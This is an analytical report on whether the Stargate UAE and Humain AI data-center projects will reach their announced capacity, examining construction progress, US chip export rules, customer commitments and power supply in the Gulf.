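# Will Stargate UAE and Saudi Arabia's Humain be built as announced?

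## What was promised, and what has been built so far?

Stargate UAE and Humain are state-backed ventures to build some of the world's largest AI data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Both were announced in May 2025, the month President Donald Trump toured the Gulf. Stargate UAE is a 1-gigawatt cluster of AI computers in Abu Dhabi, the first part of the 5-gigawatt UAE-US AI Campus. Humain is a Saudi company that aims to have 1.9 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034. The plans came with large purchases of American chips and very large pledges by both governments to invest in the United States.

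Very little of this was running in early December 2026. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were due by the end of the year, but their opening was still unconfirmed. Humain had disclosed the size of only one of its newer systems, a cloud service on Nvidia chips with a capacity of 1.1 megawatts in September. Its total was higher because it also ran AMD and Qualcomm hardware of undisclosed size. But it had announced nothing on the scale of the two sites of up to 100 megawatts each that its chief executive had promised for the second quarter.

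### The companies, and what a gigawatt means

G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, leads the campus project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls G42. Abu Dhabi also has MGX, a state-backed fund that invests in AI.

Saudi Arabia is acting through the Public Investment Fund (PIF), a sovereign wealth fund with about $900 billion. Semafor's *PIF's AI unit has already sold out its data center capacity* reports that PIF created Humain on the eve of Trump's visit by merging existing AI businesses, including Aramco Digital, an arm of the national oil company. Tareq Amin, who had run Aramco Digital, became Humain's chief executive. The merger gave Humain some working data centers from the start, but the company had not disclosed their capacity, so its growth since then is hard to measure.

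Builders describe data centers by their electric power, because power limits how many chips a site can run. Computing capacity depends on IT power, the part that reaches the computers, which excludes cooling and other overhead. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of large data centers, equates a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of IT power at the site with about 2 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that dominated AI training in 2023. Newer chips each do more work and draw more power. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports Humain's estimate that 84 megawatts would run about 27,000 of them. At that ratio, a gigawatt would run about 320,000. For comparison, Hancock's *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (2026) reports an official total of 467 megawatts for all data centers in Saudi Arabia in the first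 quarter of 2026.

Coverage of these projects often conflates announced, contracted and operating capacity. Announced capacity is what a company or government has promised. Contracted capacity is backed by a binding contract or a loan, so someone loses money if it isn't built. Operating capacity is already running. The gaps between them are wide in the Gulf. The UAE has announced 5 gigawatts, while Structure Research's *G42 signs 200MW Stargate UAE construction deal to development first 200MW phase* reports a construction contract for 200 megawatts, or 4% of that.

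### Stargate UAE

Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, attended the unveiling of the campus in Abu Dhabi on May 15, 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build it on 10 square miles and run it with several American companies, using nuclear, solar and gas power. American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers would use the computing, and could offer fast service to nearly half the world's population.

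A week later, OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced a 1-gigawatt cluster, with 200 megawatts expected to "go live in 2026". The project is named after Stargate, the data-center program OpenAI had launched in the United States that January. The UAE, which had already pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, would also invest in Stargate's American sites.

G42 builds the cluster through its subsidiary Khazna Data Centres. OpenAI and the cloud company Oracle are to operate it, and Nvidia supplies its GB300 systems, according to TechGist Africa's *G42's Stargate UAE*. The network-equipment maker Cisco and the Japanese investment group SoftBank also take part. Epoch AI thinks that G42 will probably own the chips and OpenAI will use them. The Emirati side would then bear most of the capital cost, and OpenAI would be something like a tenant.

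The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, puts the cost of Stargate UAE's gigawatt at $30 billion, and Epoch AI estimates $37.9 billion. Amin, at Humain, says the industry's average cost of building a data center is $11 million to $12 million per megawatt, or $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt. The two Stargate figures are so much higher that they very probably include the chips.

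The Commerce Department and Reuters use "first phase" to mean the whole gigawatt, while the Emirati side usually means the first 200 megawatts. Microsoft also has a 200-megawatt expansion in the UAE, but it is not part of Stargate.

OpenAI gave only a year, 2026, for the first 200 megawatts. In October 2025 G42 said that work was on course for that year and that the full gigawatt would take three years, The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025) reported. That points to late 2028. In December Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the head of Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi sovereign fund that backs G42, promised that the 200 megawatts would be "in place and ready" in the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). By that month more than 5,000 workers were on the site and had poured over 100,000 cubic metres of concrete.

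In mid-September Reuters reported that the 200 megawatts were due later in the year, and on October 26 EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) said they were still expected. Al Mubarak's date, the third quarter of 2026, has therefore probably slipped. OpenAI's looser date was still a few weeks away in early December.

The best independent evidence is a year old. Epoch AI's entry for the site, updated on November 23, 2026, lists current IT power as 0 megawatts, but the latest satellite image behind it dates from November 16, 2025. The figure is therefore not evidence that the halls were idle last month.

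Epoch AI bases its timeline on satellite images, company disclosures and chip supply. The images show that land clearing for two buildings had begun by June 9, 2025, and that both were partly built by mid-November, with no clear sign of work on any others. Epoch AI counts each building as 100 megawatts and estimated when they would open by comparing them with a similar data center in Ajman, another emirate, which has run more than a year late and has a revised due date of December 2026. In November 2025 the Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind the one in Ajman, but construction was moving faster. Epoch AI concluded that both sites would be ready at about the same time, and forecast December 1, 2026, for the first 200 megawatts, with computing equal to about 253,000 H100s. That date has passed, but Epoch AI has not reported seeing the buildings in operation.

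Epoch AI projects that the full gigawatt will be complete in the first quarter of 2028, with a median estimate of January. In the optimistic scenario, work on the remaining eight buildings all starts in December 2025 and each takes 18 months, like the first two, so the cluster is finished by the third quarter of 2027. Epoch AI thinks it more realistic that the builders would stagger the starts over several months, as they did at Stargate's site in Abilene, Texas. If each building takes 18 months, work on the last of the eight must have started by about July 2026 to meet the January date. A satellite image from November 2025 cannot show whether work on any of them had started by then, and in February 2026 a war began in which Iran fired missiles and drones at the Gulf states. The projection may still be right, and a new satellite image could show whether the buildings were started in time.

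G42's account is consistent with this. The company told Reuters in September that work on the campus was "progressing as planned", and OpenAI spoke of "good progress". G42's plan from October 2025 ends in late 2028, so the company could be on schedule and still finish most of a year after Epoch AI's date. Sources in the same Reuters report described a redesign after the Iranian attacks, in which the first gigawatt is built with added protection and the rest probably moves to other sites around the country. G42's statement is believable for the two buildings under way, but it is hard to tell whether "as planned" refers to the original plan or the redesign for the other 4 gigawatts.

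### Humain

Since 2025, Humain has kept its targets of 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and over 6 gigawatts by 2034. EnterpriseAM, citing Amin's interview with the *Financial Times*, gives the 2034 target as 6.6 gigawatts and the cost as about $77 billion. More recently, Amin told Martin (2026), in *The 'Switzerland' of AI*, that Humain had declared "a build towards 3 gigawatts", but gave no year.

The Nvidia cloud is the only one of the new systems with a published size. Ismail (2026), in *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA-powered AI Cloud in Saudi Arabia*, reports that on September 1 the cloud had 1.1 megawatts in operation, with more than 90% of the cluster in use, and that Humain plans to reach 35.1 megawatts by 2027. At the power per processor that Humain gives for the same type of Nvidia system, 1.1 megawatts is enough for fewer than 500 processors. One customer, the Saudi Ministry of Commerce, uses the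 cloud for inspections and fraud detection.

That figure is a minimum for the company as a whole. AMD (2026) announced on August 31 that its MI355X processors were live in Saudi Arabia and serving Humain's customers. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle* describes the software company Adobe moving some of its AI work onto Humain machines with Qualcomm chips. Neither source gives the size of the deployment. Humain also hosts an older center with the American chipmaker Groq for inference, which means running finished models for users. The two companies call it the largest of its kind in the world.

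The sources for the terms of Humain's many partnerships vary in reliability. Fortune (2025) reported the original AMD deal as $10 billion for 500 megawatts within five years. Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership* (2025) is the official document for the deal with AWS, Amazon's cloud arm, but the size in the table comes from vision2030.pages.dev, an anonymous website. The least reliable figure here is the 500 megawatts for xAI, the company Elon Musk founded and in which Humain invested $3 billion. It comes from Saudi Compute, another anonymous site.

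| Partner | Size announced | How firm | Known to be running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Up to 500 MW in five years (May 2025); up to 600,000 processors in three years, in Saudi Arabia and the US (November 2025) | "Up to"; 70 MW of the newest order still needs final agreements | 1.1 MW |
| AMD and Cisco | 500 MW in five years; now up to 1 GW by 2030 | Joint venture, with volumes "up to" | One system, size undisclosed |
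| AWS | More than $5 billion; up to 150,000 AI chips | "Up to"; no known binding volume | No known capacity |
| xAI | 500 MW | No known binding terms | No known capacity |
| Qualcomm | 200 MW, starting in 2026 | A target | Some chips, size undisclosed |

The companies' wording is the best guide to how binding these deals are. Covington (2025), the law firm that advised Qualcomm, wrote that Humain "is targeting" 200 megawatts. AMD, Cisco and Humain "plan to deploy up to" 250 megawatts in their next phase. Humain could take a tenth of these amounts without contradicting either statement. Some firm orders may well exist, since Humain could hardly run Nvidia and AMD machines without having bought them, but no partner has published a minimum order.

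Nvidia's deal has also grown in total while its commitment to Saudi Arabia has become vaguer. The May 2025 plan was for several hundred thousand processors inside the kingdom. That November, the companies raised the number to 600,000 but added the United States as a location, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*. The split between the two countries is unclear.

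In October 2026 Humain announced a further expansion with Nvidia of up to 84 megawatts. EconoTimes, drawing on The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026), describes two stages. Installation of the first 14 megawatts, about 6,000 Blackwell processors, should start in the last quarter of 2026. Another 70 megawatts, about 21,000 of the newer Vera Rubin processors, should follow in 2027, with 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer by June and 20 for Humain's own cloud in July or August.

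Humain did not say whether the 84 megawatts were additional to its earlier plans, but 34 of them appear not to be. The 1.1 megawatts already running, plus the 14, plus the 20 for Humain's cloud, make 35.1 megawatts, exactly the goal Humain had given for its cloud seven weeks earlier. If the match is not a coincidence, the October announcement added only the 50 megawatts for the American customer.

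Humain has a poor record on dates so far. In 2025 Amin told the *Financial Times* that a first 50 megawatts, with 18,000 Nvidia chips, would open in 2026. That August he said sites in Riyadh and Dammam would launch in the second quarter of 2026 with as much as 100 megawatts each, according to Bloomberg Law's *Saudi's Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025). By September 2026 the Nvidia cloud had 1.1 megawatts and a plan to reach 35 the following year. The AMD venture is also behind schedule. Saudi Compute lists the venture's first phase as 100 megawatts starting in 2026, but AMD now expects the next capacity to begin coming online in the second half of 2027, though the phase has grown to 250 megawatts. American chip approvals came only in November 2025, which explains some of the delay.

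Amin says he is deliberately holding the pace. He told Martin that all of his capacity "is sold before it's deployed" and that he matches construction to signed customers because lenders ask first who the buyer is. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA AI cloud* says the 90% usage confirms that demand exceeds supply, but acknowledges that the cluster is a small fraction of what Humain has committed to build. The point about lenders is sound, but the usage figure is weaker evidence. A ministry and a few companies can fill 1.1 megawatts, so high usage at that scale is little evidence of who would fill 1,900.

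Construction is a better test, and it picked up in the autumn of 2026. Humain and the developer DataVolt have started work on the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus* reports that the cloud company Nebius has signed a preliminary agreement for up to half of it. In Riyadh, an Egyptian-Indian joint venture won a contract to build a Humain data center, according to MEED's *Joint venture wins Riyadh data centre construction deal* (2026). Ten days after that report, MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reported that Humain was inviting bids for another, worth about $1 billion, with an option to double it.

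Humain has also picked a contractor for the infrastructure of a 6-gigawatt campus. MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) describes the terms as "early contractor involvement", which means the builder helps with the design before a full construction price is agreed. This is progress, but far short of a contract for 6 gigawatts. Known loans for chips cover even less capacity. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), a company blog post, reports that a November loan pays for enough chips to fill about 25 megawatts.

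The parts of Humain's plan that have both a size and a year total about 435 megawatts, or less if some of AMD's chips go into the Oxagon halls. That is under a quarter of the 2030 target. Humain's cloud should reach 35 megawatts in 2027, and the American customer's share is another 50. AMD's next phase is up to 250, and Oxagon's first 100 should be available in 2028, according to Sharikat Mubasher's *HUMAIN, DataVolt to develop 100MW of 360MW AI Data Center in NEOM* (2026). Oxagon's first capacity is due about two years after the start of work. At that pace, Humain would have to break ground on most of the remaining 1.5 gigawatts by the end of 2028 to meet its target.

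## Will the United States let the chips in, and who will use them?

The wait for US export approvals delayed both projects for most of 2025. Nvidia and AMD needed a license from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to sell advanced AI chips to most buyers in the Gulf. By December 2026 BIS had dropped this requirement for the main buyers in the UAE, though for G42 only until April 2027. Sales to Saudi Arabia still required a license. By then, the larger uncertainty was who would use the chips. Microsoft was already running chips in the UAE, but OpenAI had not said how much of Stargate UAE it was bound to pay for.

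### From promise to shipment

Fortune (2025) reported that in May 2025 the Trump administration was considering a deal to let the UAE import 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year until 2027. The preliminary agreement that followed covered five years, according to *American National Security for Sale*, a report by the Senate Banking Committee's Democratic minority. It set aside 100,000 chips a year, a fifth of the total, for G42 and the rest for American companies with data centers in the UAE.

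The first licenses, in autumn 2025, excluded G42. American companies would operate all the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*, citing Bloomberg. Future rounds of licenses would depend on how Emirati investment in the United States progressed. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reported that G42 protested, saying it had the protocols to house and own such chips safely.

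The Commerce Department relented on November 19, 2025, and approved chip sales to G42 and Humain. Each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, Nvidia's best processor at the time. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) recommended making those requirements public.

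Humain received its first Nvidia shipment in December. Young reports in *Saudi PIF-backed HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* that Amin wanted everything "up and running before the start of the new year". But the Nvidia cloud that Humain opened the following September had room for fewer than 500 processors. Either the first shipment was small, or most of its chips are running somewhere Humain has not described.

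The UAE waited longer for its chips. *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips*, in The National, reports that the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced on May 8, 2026 that a first batch had arrived and more was on the way. This must have been the first batch under the new agreement, since Microsoft already had Nvidia chips in the country. Al Otaiba did not say how many chips had arrived. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) says that G42 had received only this first batch by July.

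### What 35,000 chips amount to

Humain puts its latest Nvidia order at 84 megawatts for about 27,000 processors, or 3.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, 35,000 chips would fill roughly 110 megawatts of data center capacity.

Most of that order, however, is for Vera Rubin processors, which draw more power than the GB300s that Commerce used as the unit for its approvals. The order's first stage is probably a better guide to the 2025 approvals because it consists only of Blackwell chips, the same generation as the GB300.

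| Basis | Power per chip | Space filled by 35,000 chips | Chips per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humain's whole order | 3.1 kW | 110 MW | 320,000 |
| Humain's Blackwell stage | 2.3 kW | 80 MW | 430,000 |
| Leber and colleagues | 2.9 kW | 100 MW | 350,000 |
| Middle East Institute | 2.0 kW | 70 MW | 500,000 |

On any of these figures, G42's approval covered only between a third and just over half of the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE. But G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in January that the first deliveries would bring all 200 megawatts online, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. That would have required OpenAI or Oracle to bring in chips under their own licenses, or G42 to get a further approval.

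The May 2025 quota was much larger, at half a million chips a year. Each year's chips would fill 1 to 1.6 gigawatts, enough for the whole 5-gigawatt campus within about five years. G42's one-fifth share would fill only 200 to 310 megawatts a year. If G42 owns all the chips in Stargate UAE, as Epoch AI thinks likely, filling the first gigawatt from its share would have taken three to five years.

### The rule of July 10, 2026

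BIS removed that limit in July. Its rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, keeps the license requirement for advanced chips going to the UAE but exempts shipments in which the recipient and every end user are approved. UAE government agencies qualify, including the armed forces, but state-owned companies and government contractors do not. Eight American companies and their subsidiaries also qualify: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The only Emirati companies that qualify are G42 and its cloud-computing arm, Core42.

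Other companies can apply to join, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide. MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment fund, still needs licenses, but BIS says it intends to review the applications favorably.

The rule doesn't cap the number of chips. BIS calls the exemption "consistent with" the May 2025 agreement, so the two governments may still treat 500,000 chips a year as a ceiling. But an exporter who ships to an approved company no longer has to ask for permission. Leber and colleagues conclude that G42 and similar companies can now buy millions of chips.

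The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. To stay on the list, they must "become U.S. companies" by then or get new approval. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule does not define "become U.S. companies." It could mean American incorporation, American majority ownership or both.

G42 seems to be preparing for the stricter reading. Its executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report cited by TNW. Another option is to set up a new company in the United States. G42 had made no final decision and declined to comment. Microsoft, which paid $1.5 billion for its stake in 2024, and the American private equity firm Silver Lake are already shareholders. But a majority sale would require Sheikh Tahnoun to give up formal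 control of the country's main AI company.

If the exemption lapsed, G42 would keep the chips it had already received but would need a license for new ones. The American companies' exemption has no end date, so Stargate UAE could keep growing if OpenAI or Oracle bought the chips and took delivery of them. The American side would then be paying for the most expensive part of the project, the reverse of the arrangement Epoch AI describes.

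TNW argues that no operator can finance several gigawatts on access it has to earn again. This is too strong for the first gigawatt, since G42 began building before it had a license for any of these chips. The deadline may even speed up purchases, because G42 has a reason to take delivery of as many chips as it can before April. An extension also looks likely, because the administration that set the deadline can move it with a notice and has loosened the terms for G42 twice since the autumn of 2025.

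The risk is greater for the other 4 gigawatts. Leber and colleagues think a new US administration might not uphold the decision. The next president takes office in January 2029, just after the date G42 has set for finishing the first gigawatt.

### Saudi Arabia's position

Saudi Arabia has no comparable exemption, so Humain depends on individual licenses. Its one published approval covers 35,000 GB300-equivalents, about 6% of the 600,000 Nvidia processors it plans to install over three years, though some of the 600,000 are for sites in the United States.

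Even the 84-megawatt order may exceed the approval. It includes about 6,000 Blackwell chips and about 21,000 Vera Rubins. The Blackwells leave room for 29,000 GB300-equivalents, so the order will go over the limit if BIS counts each Vera Rubin as more than about 1.4 GB300s, which is likely given how much faster they are. Any AMD chips sold under the same approval would use it up sooner. Unless Humain has unannounced later licenses, it will have to go back to BIS in 2027.

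Saudi Arabia has reason to hope for better terms. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to become the template for other Gulf countries, and Leber and colleagues have no doubt that Saudi Arabia will ask for the same. But Humain's 2030 target requires roughly 600,000 to 800,000 chips, and under current terms American officials would have to approve nearly all of those going to the kingdom.

### The security dispute

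Critics of the exports worry most that the computing will end up serving China, and G42's past gives them reason to. The company once worked closely with Huawei, the Chinese technology group. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee also cite press reports that American intelligence caught G42 supplying technology that China used to improve its missiles. G42 removed its Huawei equipment to secure Microsoft's investment. Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, told Congress in February that to the best of his knowledge the company had cut its ties to China.

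China can benefit from the chips without smuggling them, since a Chinese company can rent computing in Abu Dhabi over the internet. The United States used to restrict such rentals through conditions in its export licenses. Leber and colleagues argue that the July rule removed these conditions along with the licenses, and that the UAE made no visible new security commitments in return. They also fear that AI models hosted in the Gulf will be harder to protect from theft, because the United States gave up some of its legal authority over the sites.

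BIS justifies easing export controls for the UAE by citing the country's record as a military partner, including in the war with Iran, and its commitment to stop sensitive technology from being diverted (BIS, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE*, 2026). BIS also keeps an export control officer there. Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba makes a similar case, saying the United States has already trusted the UAE with civilian nuclear technology and the most advanced US defense systems (Al Otaiba, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba*, 2026). Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary "inaccurate" and said the UAE's new export status would strengthen AI security (Combs, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, 2026).

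The defenders' most concrete safeguard is a monitoring system that would show American officials who is using G42's clusters. Helberg told Congress in February that G42 had agreed to build it. Two months later the State Department said G42 and its partners were still "exploring" the idea, according to Bloomberg's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). In the same statement, the department said G42's separate secure computing environment was already operational. The July rule exempts G42 without requiring either the monitoring system or the secure environment.

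A second BIS rule, in force since November 19, 2026, closes much of the rental gap. It requires a license anywhere in the world when a seller knows the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure for chips, or about 760 H100s. Linked data centers count together. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or risk losing access to future chips.

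This rule very probably binds G42 and the eight American companies too, because BIS placed it in part 744 of the export regulations. Under the July rule, being on the UAE list does not override part 744. The part 744 rule addresses the objection that Chinese companies could freely rent large clusters in Abu Dhabi. They could still rent smaller amounts, and enforcement depends on what the seller knows about the data center's customers. The rule should have little commercial effect on Stargate UAE, since OpenAI is the intended user. It would matter more to a Gulf operator with empty data halls and willing Chinese customers.

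Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, predicted that the July rule would slow the American buildout and put the world's largest data centers in the UAE instead, according to MENA Startup Digest's *US Scraps AI Chip Export Curbs for UAE, Supercharging G42's Gigawatt-Scale Ambitions*. BIS replies that the UAE has promised matching investments in American AI infrastructure. McGuire's concern would be serious if the full campus were filled with chips during a shortage, because the rule sets no limit that would protect American buyers. Deliveries so far have been too small to slow the American buildout.

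Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, raised the risk of diversion to China in July and called on Commerce officials to explain the decision, The Edge Singapore reported. Her committee's Democrats also see a conflict of interest. Their report describes how MGX used a stablecoin, a digital token pegged to the dollar, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, issued the stablecoin. MGX's plan became public in May 2025, the month of the chip agreement. Four days before Trump's inauguration, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoun had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty.

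Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee write that this raises "the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme. Helberg rejects the suggestion and argues that the United States wants to export AI chips anyway. The sequence of events does not prove a quid pro quo, and no authority has found wrongdoing, but the sequence gives a future Congress or president an extra reason to reopen the deal. The terms could tighten sooner, because in early December Congress was weighing stricter chip controls in its annual defense bill.

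### Who has committed to use the computers

Even if the United States allows the chips in, nobody has to buy them, and sellers' forecasts provide little information about demand in the Gulf. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued since at least 2024 that every country needs to produce its own AI. In August 2025 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that revenue from sovereign AI, the company's term for computing bought by or for national governments, would exceed $20 billion that fiscal year, more than double the previous year's total.

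That forecast covered the whole world and gave no figure for the Gulf. The Gulf's share must have been small, because the fiscal year ended in January 2026, only weeks after Humain's first delivery and months before the UAE's. Governments elsewhere were evidently buying in volume, which supports Huang's general claim. But a sale to G42 or Humain would show only that a state-backed builder had bought chips, and the builder would still have to find someone to use them.

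Microsoft's program is better evidence, because the company spends its own money and has its own customers. In November 2025 it said the UAE program would total $15.2 billion from 2023 to 2029. About $10 billion is for data centers and equipment, and the rest includes its stake in G42 and local running costs. Microsoft said it had computing capacity in the country equal to 21,500 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and was using it to serve AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. It also had licenses for the equivalent of another 60,400. The number of physical chips is much lower, since one GB300 does the work of many A100s.

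Microsoft then announced a 200-megawatt expansion with G42's Khazna, due to start opening before the end of 2026. The expansion is as large as the first phase of Stargate UAE, and Microsoft has a record of using what it installs. This suggests that an American cloud company can use hundreds of megawatts in the UAE, but it does not show that there is demand for 5 gigawatts.

OpenAI's commitment is harder to measure. When it announced Stargate UAE, it did not say how much of the computing it would pay for or for how long. It may have privately signed a binding lease for the two 100-megawatt halls, since G42 would have been rash to build them without one. There is less reason to assume that a lease covers the remaining 800 megawatts.

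OpenAI has shown it is willing to drop capacity it no longer wants. It withdrew from a planned expansion at the first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, even though chips there needed no export license. Like that expansion, the later halls in Abu Dhabi are part of an announced total, but OpenAI has disclosed no obligation to fill them. If it withdrew, the July rule would let G42 offer the space to seven other American companies without a new chip license, at least until April.

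Humain's prospects depend on fewer known customers. The two largest with a stated size are the unnamed American company and Nebius, whose agreement is still preliminary. Each would take up to 50 megawatts, for a combined maximum of about 5% of the capacity Humain plans to have by 2030.

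## Can the Gulf power, cool and protect gigawatt data centers?

A data center that draws 1 gigawatt around the clock uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year. The full 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi would use 43.8 TWh, about a quarter of the 173 TWh that the UAE used in 2025.

*UAE data centre power demand to double by 2030*, published by the research firm Wood Mackenzie in March 2026, forecasts that all the country's data centers together will use a little over 6 TWh in 2030, up from 3 TWh in 2025. Six TWh a year is an average draw of about 0.7 gigawatts. G42 plans to finish Stargate UAE's gigawatt in late 2028, and Epoch AI expects it earlier that year. If Stargate UAE runs at full power in 2030, it will use more electricity than Wood Mackenzie forecasts for all the country's data centers.

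Some of the gap may come from what each number counts. Data centers seldom run at full power, and owners fill new halls over months. Wood Mackenzie's summary has no breakdown by project, and its forecast may leave out electricity generated on site. Cooling widens the gap, because the gigawatt covers only IT power. Amazon measured 25% overhead for cooling and other uses at its UAE sites in 2025. With the same overhead, the cluster would use almost 11 TWh a year at full power. To fit into 3 TWh of growth, it would have to run at 27% of capacity, and no other data center in the country could increase its electricity use. A slow start is unlikely to explain such low use more than a year after completion.

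A smaller buildout fits the forecast much better. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE and Microsoft's separate 200-megawatt expansion, running at 70% of capacity with the same overhead, would add 3.1 TWh a year. In effect, Wood Mackenzie is forecasting that little will be running in 2030 beyond the halls due to open about now. It expects total Emirati demand to reach 225 TWh in 2040, 52 TWh more than in 2025, and the full campus with its cooling would use all of that increase.

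The forecast may be too low. Hundt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), lawyers at King & Spalding, think data centers could take a far larger share of demand, in their guide *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026*. *AI power demand underestimated, say 81% of energy executives* (Essaid, 2026) reports a survey for Adipec, Abu Dhabi's annual energy conference, in which 81% of energy executives said current forecasts understate AI's power needs. Energy executives have an interest in giving that answer. Abu Dhabi's orders for power plants are better evidence because the state has committed money to them.

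### Power plants in the UAE

| Source | Size | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Barakah nuclear plant | 5.6 GW | Running |
| Al Dhafra gas plant | 1 GW | Under construction, due by May 2027 |
| Solar plant with batteries | 5.2 GW of panels, 19 GWh of storage | Under construction, due in 2027 |
| Taweelah C gas plant | 2.6 GW | Construction contract signed |
| Al Nouf gas plant | Up to 3.3 GW | Planned |
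| More reactors | None specified | No approved plan |

Barakah's four reactors generate about 40 TWh a year, slightly less than the full campus would use, and other customers already depend on it. New reactors are a distant prospect. MEED's *AI accelerates UAE power generation projects sector* (2025) reported that the tender for the plant's next phase could slip by a year or two. In October 2026 the World Nuclear Association's *United Arab Emirates* (2026) listed no reactor as planned or proposed. The campus can therefore claim nuclear power this decade only by drawing on the existing reactors, and other plants would have to replace that electricity for existing customers.

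The Al Dhafra gas plant is the one most clearly meant for AI. Zawya reports that it will supply data-center projects and that banks are lending about 85% of its cost of 3.6 billion dirhams (about $1 billion). TAQA, Abu Dhabi's state-controlled energy company, owns the plant and has a 24-year contract to sell its electricity to the Emirates Water and Electricity Company (EWEC), the emirate's single state buyer. Abu Dhabi chose an open-cycle design, which is quick to build but wastes the heat in the turbines' exhaust. Four turbines from the Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia should start by May 2027, according to Enerdata. If the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE open on time, they will need power from the existing grid for several months before the plant starts.

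These are very probably the same turbines that AIgazine, summarizing the research firm SemiAnalysis, places on the Stargate site. AIgazine gives the four a combined rating of about 1.3 gigawatts, which desert heat cuts to about 1 gigawatt. That would be roughly enough for the computers in the finished cluster but not their cooling, and it would leave no spare turbine for repairs, so the cluster will need the wider grid even when the plant is complete.

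The solar project's batteries could supply a gigawatt for 19 hours, long enough to last the night, so it can run much like a conventional power station. Work began in October 2025, according to Rahman's *UAE's clean energy capacity to exceed 22GW by 2031*. Taweelah C is at an earlier stage. In June 2026, China Energy Engineering Corporation won a $1.7 billion contract to build it, according to Yicai's *China's CEEC Rises After Signing USD1.7 Billion EPC Deal* (2026). Neither project is reserved for data centers. With these two projects and Al Dhafra, the first gigawatt looks well supplied, but the other four would need plants that nobody has yet contracted to build.

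The new gas plants will also need more fuel. An open-cycle plant turns somewhat less than 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity, so generating a gigawatt takes roughly 200 million cubic feet of gas a day. In November 2026 the state oil company Adnoc approved a field at Ruwais that will produce 345 million cubic feet of raw gas a day from 2029, MEED reported. Al Dhafra at full power would burn more than half that amount, and it is due to open two years before the field starts producing. The UAE also imports gas by pipeline from Qatar, which is within range of Iranian missiles too, so the war has made domestic gas more valuable.

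The backers' best argument is that the state can act quickly. EWEC forecasts demand, orders plants and decides which ones run, so Abu Dhabi can match new generation to a data center without waiting for private investors. Hundt and colleagues cite Al Dhafra as an example. Karen Young, an energy scholar at Columbia University, told MEED that other markets would find this model hard to copy and that it put the UAE ahead of Saudi Arabia. Long contracts with a state buyer also lower the price of power, because lenders regard the income as safe.

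The same system limits what American tenants can do for themselves. Wood Mackenzie notes that elsewhere the largest cloud companies sign 15-year contracts with developers, who then build new wind or solar farms. Emirati rules do not allow this, so a tenant can only install rooftop panels, buy certificates or build a plant connected directly to its site. If EWEC orders too little power, its customers have few ways to make up the shortage.

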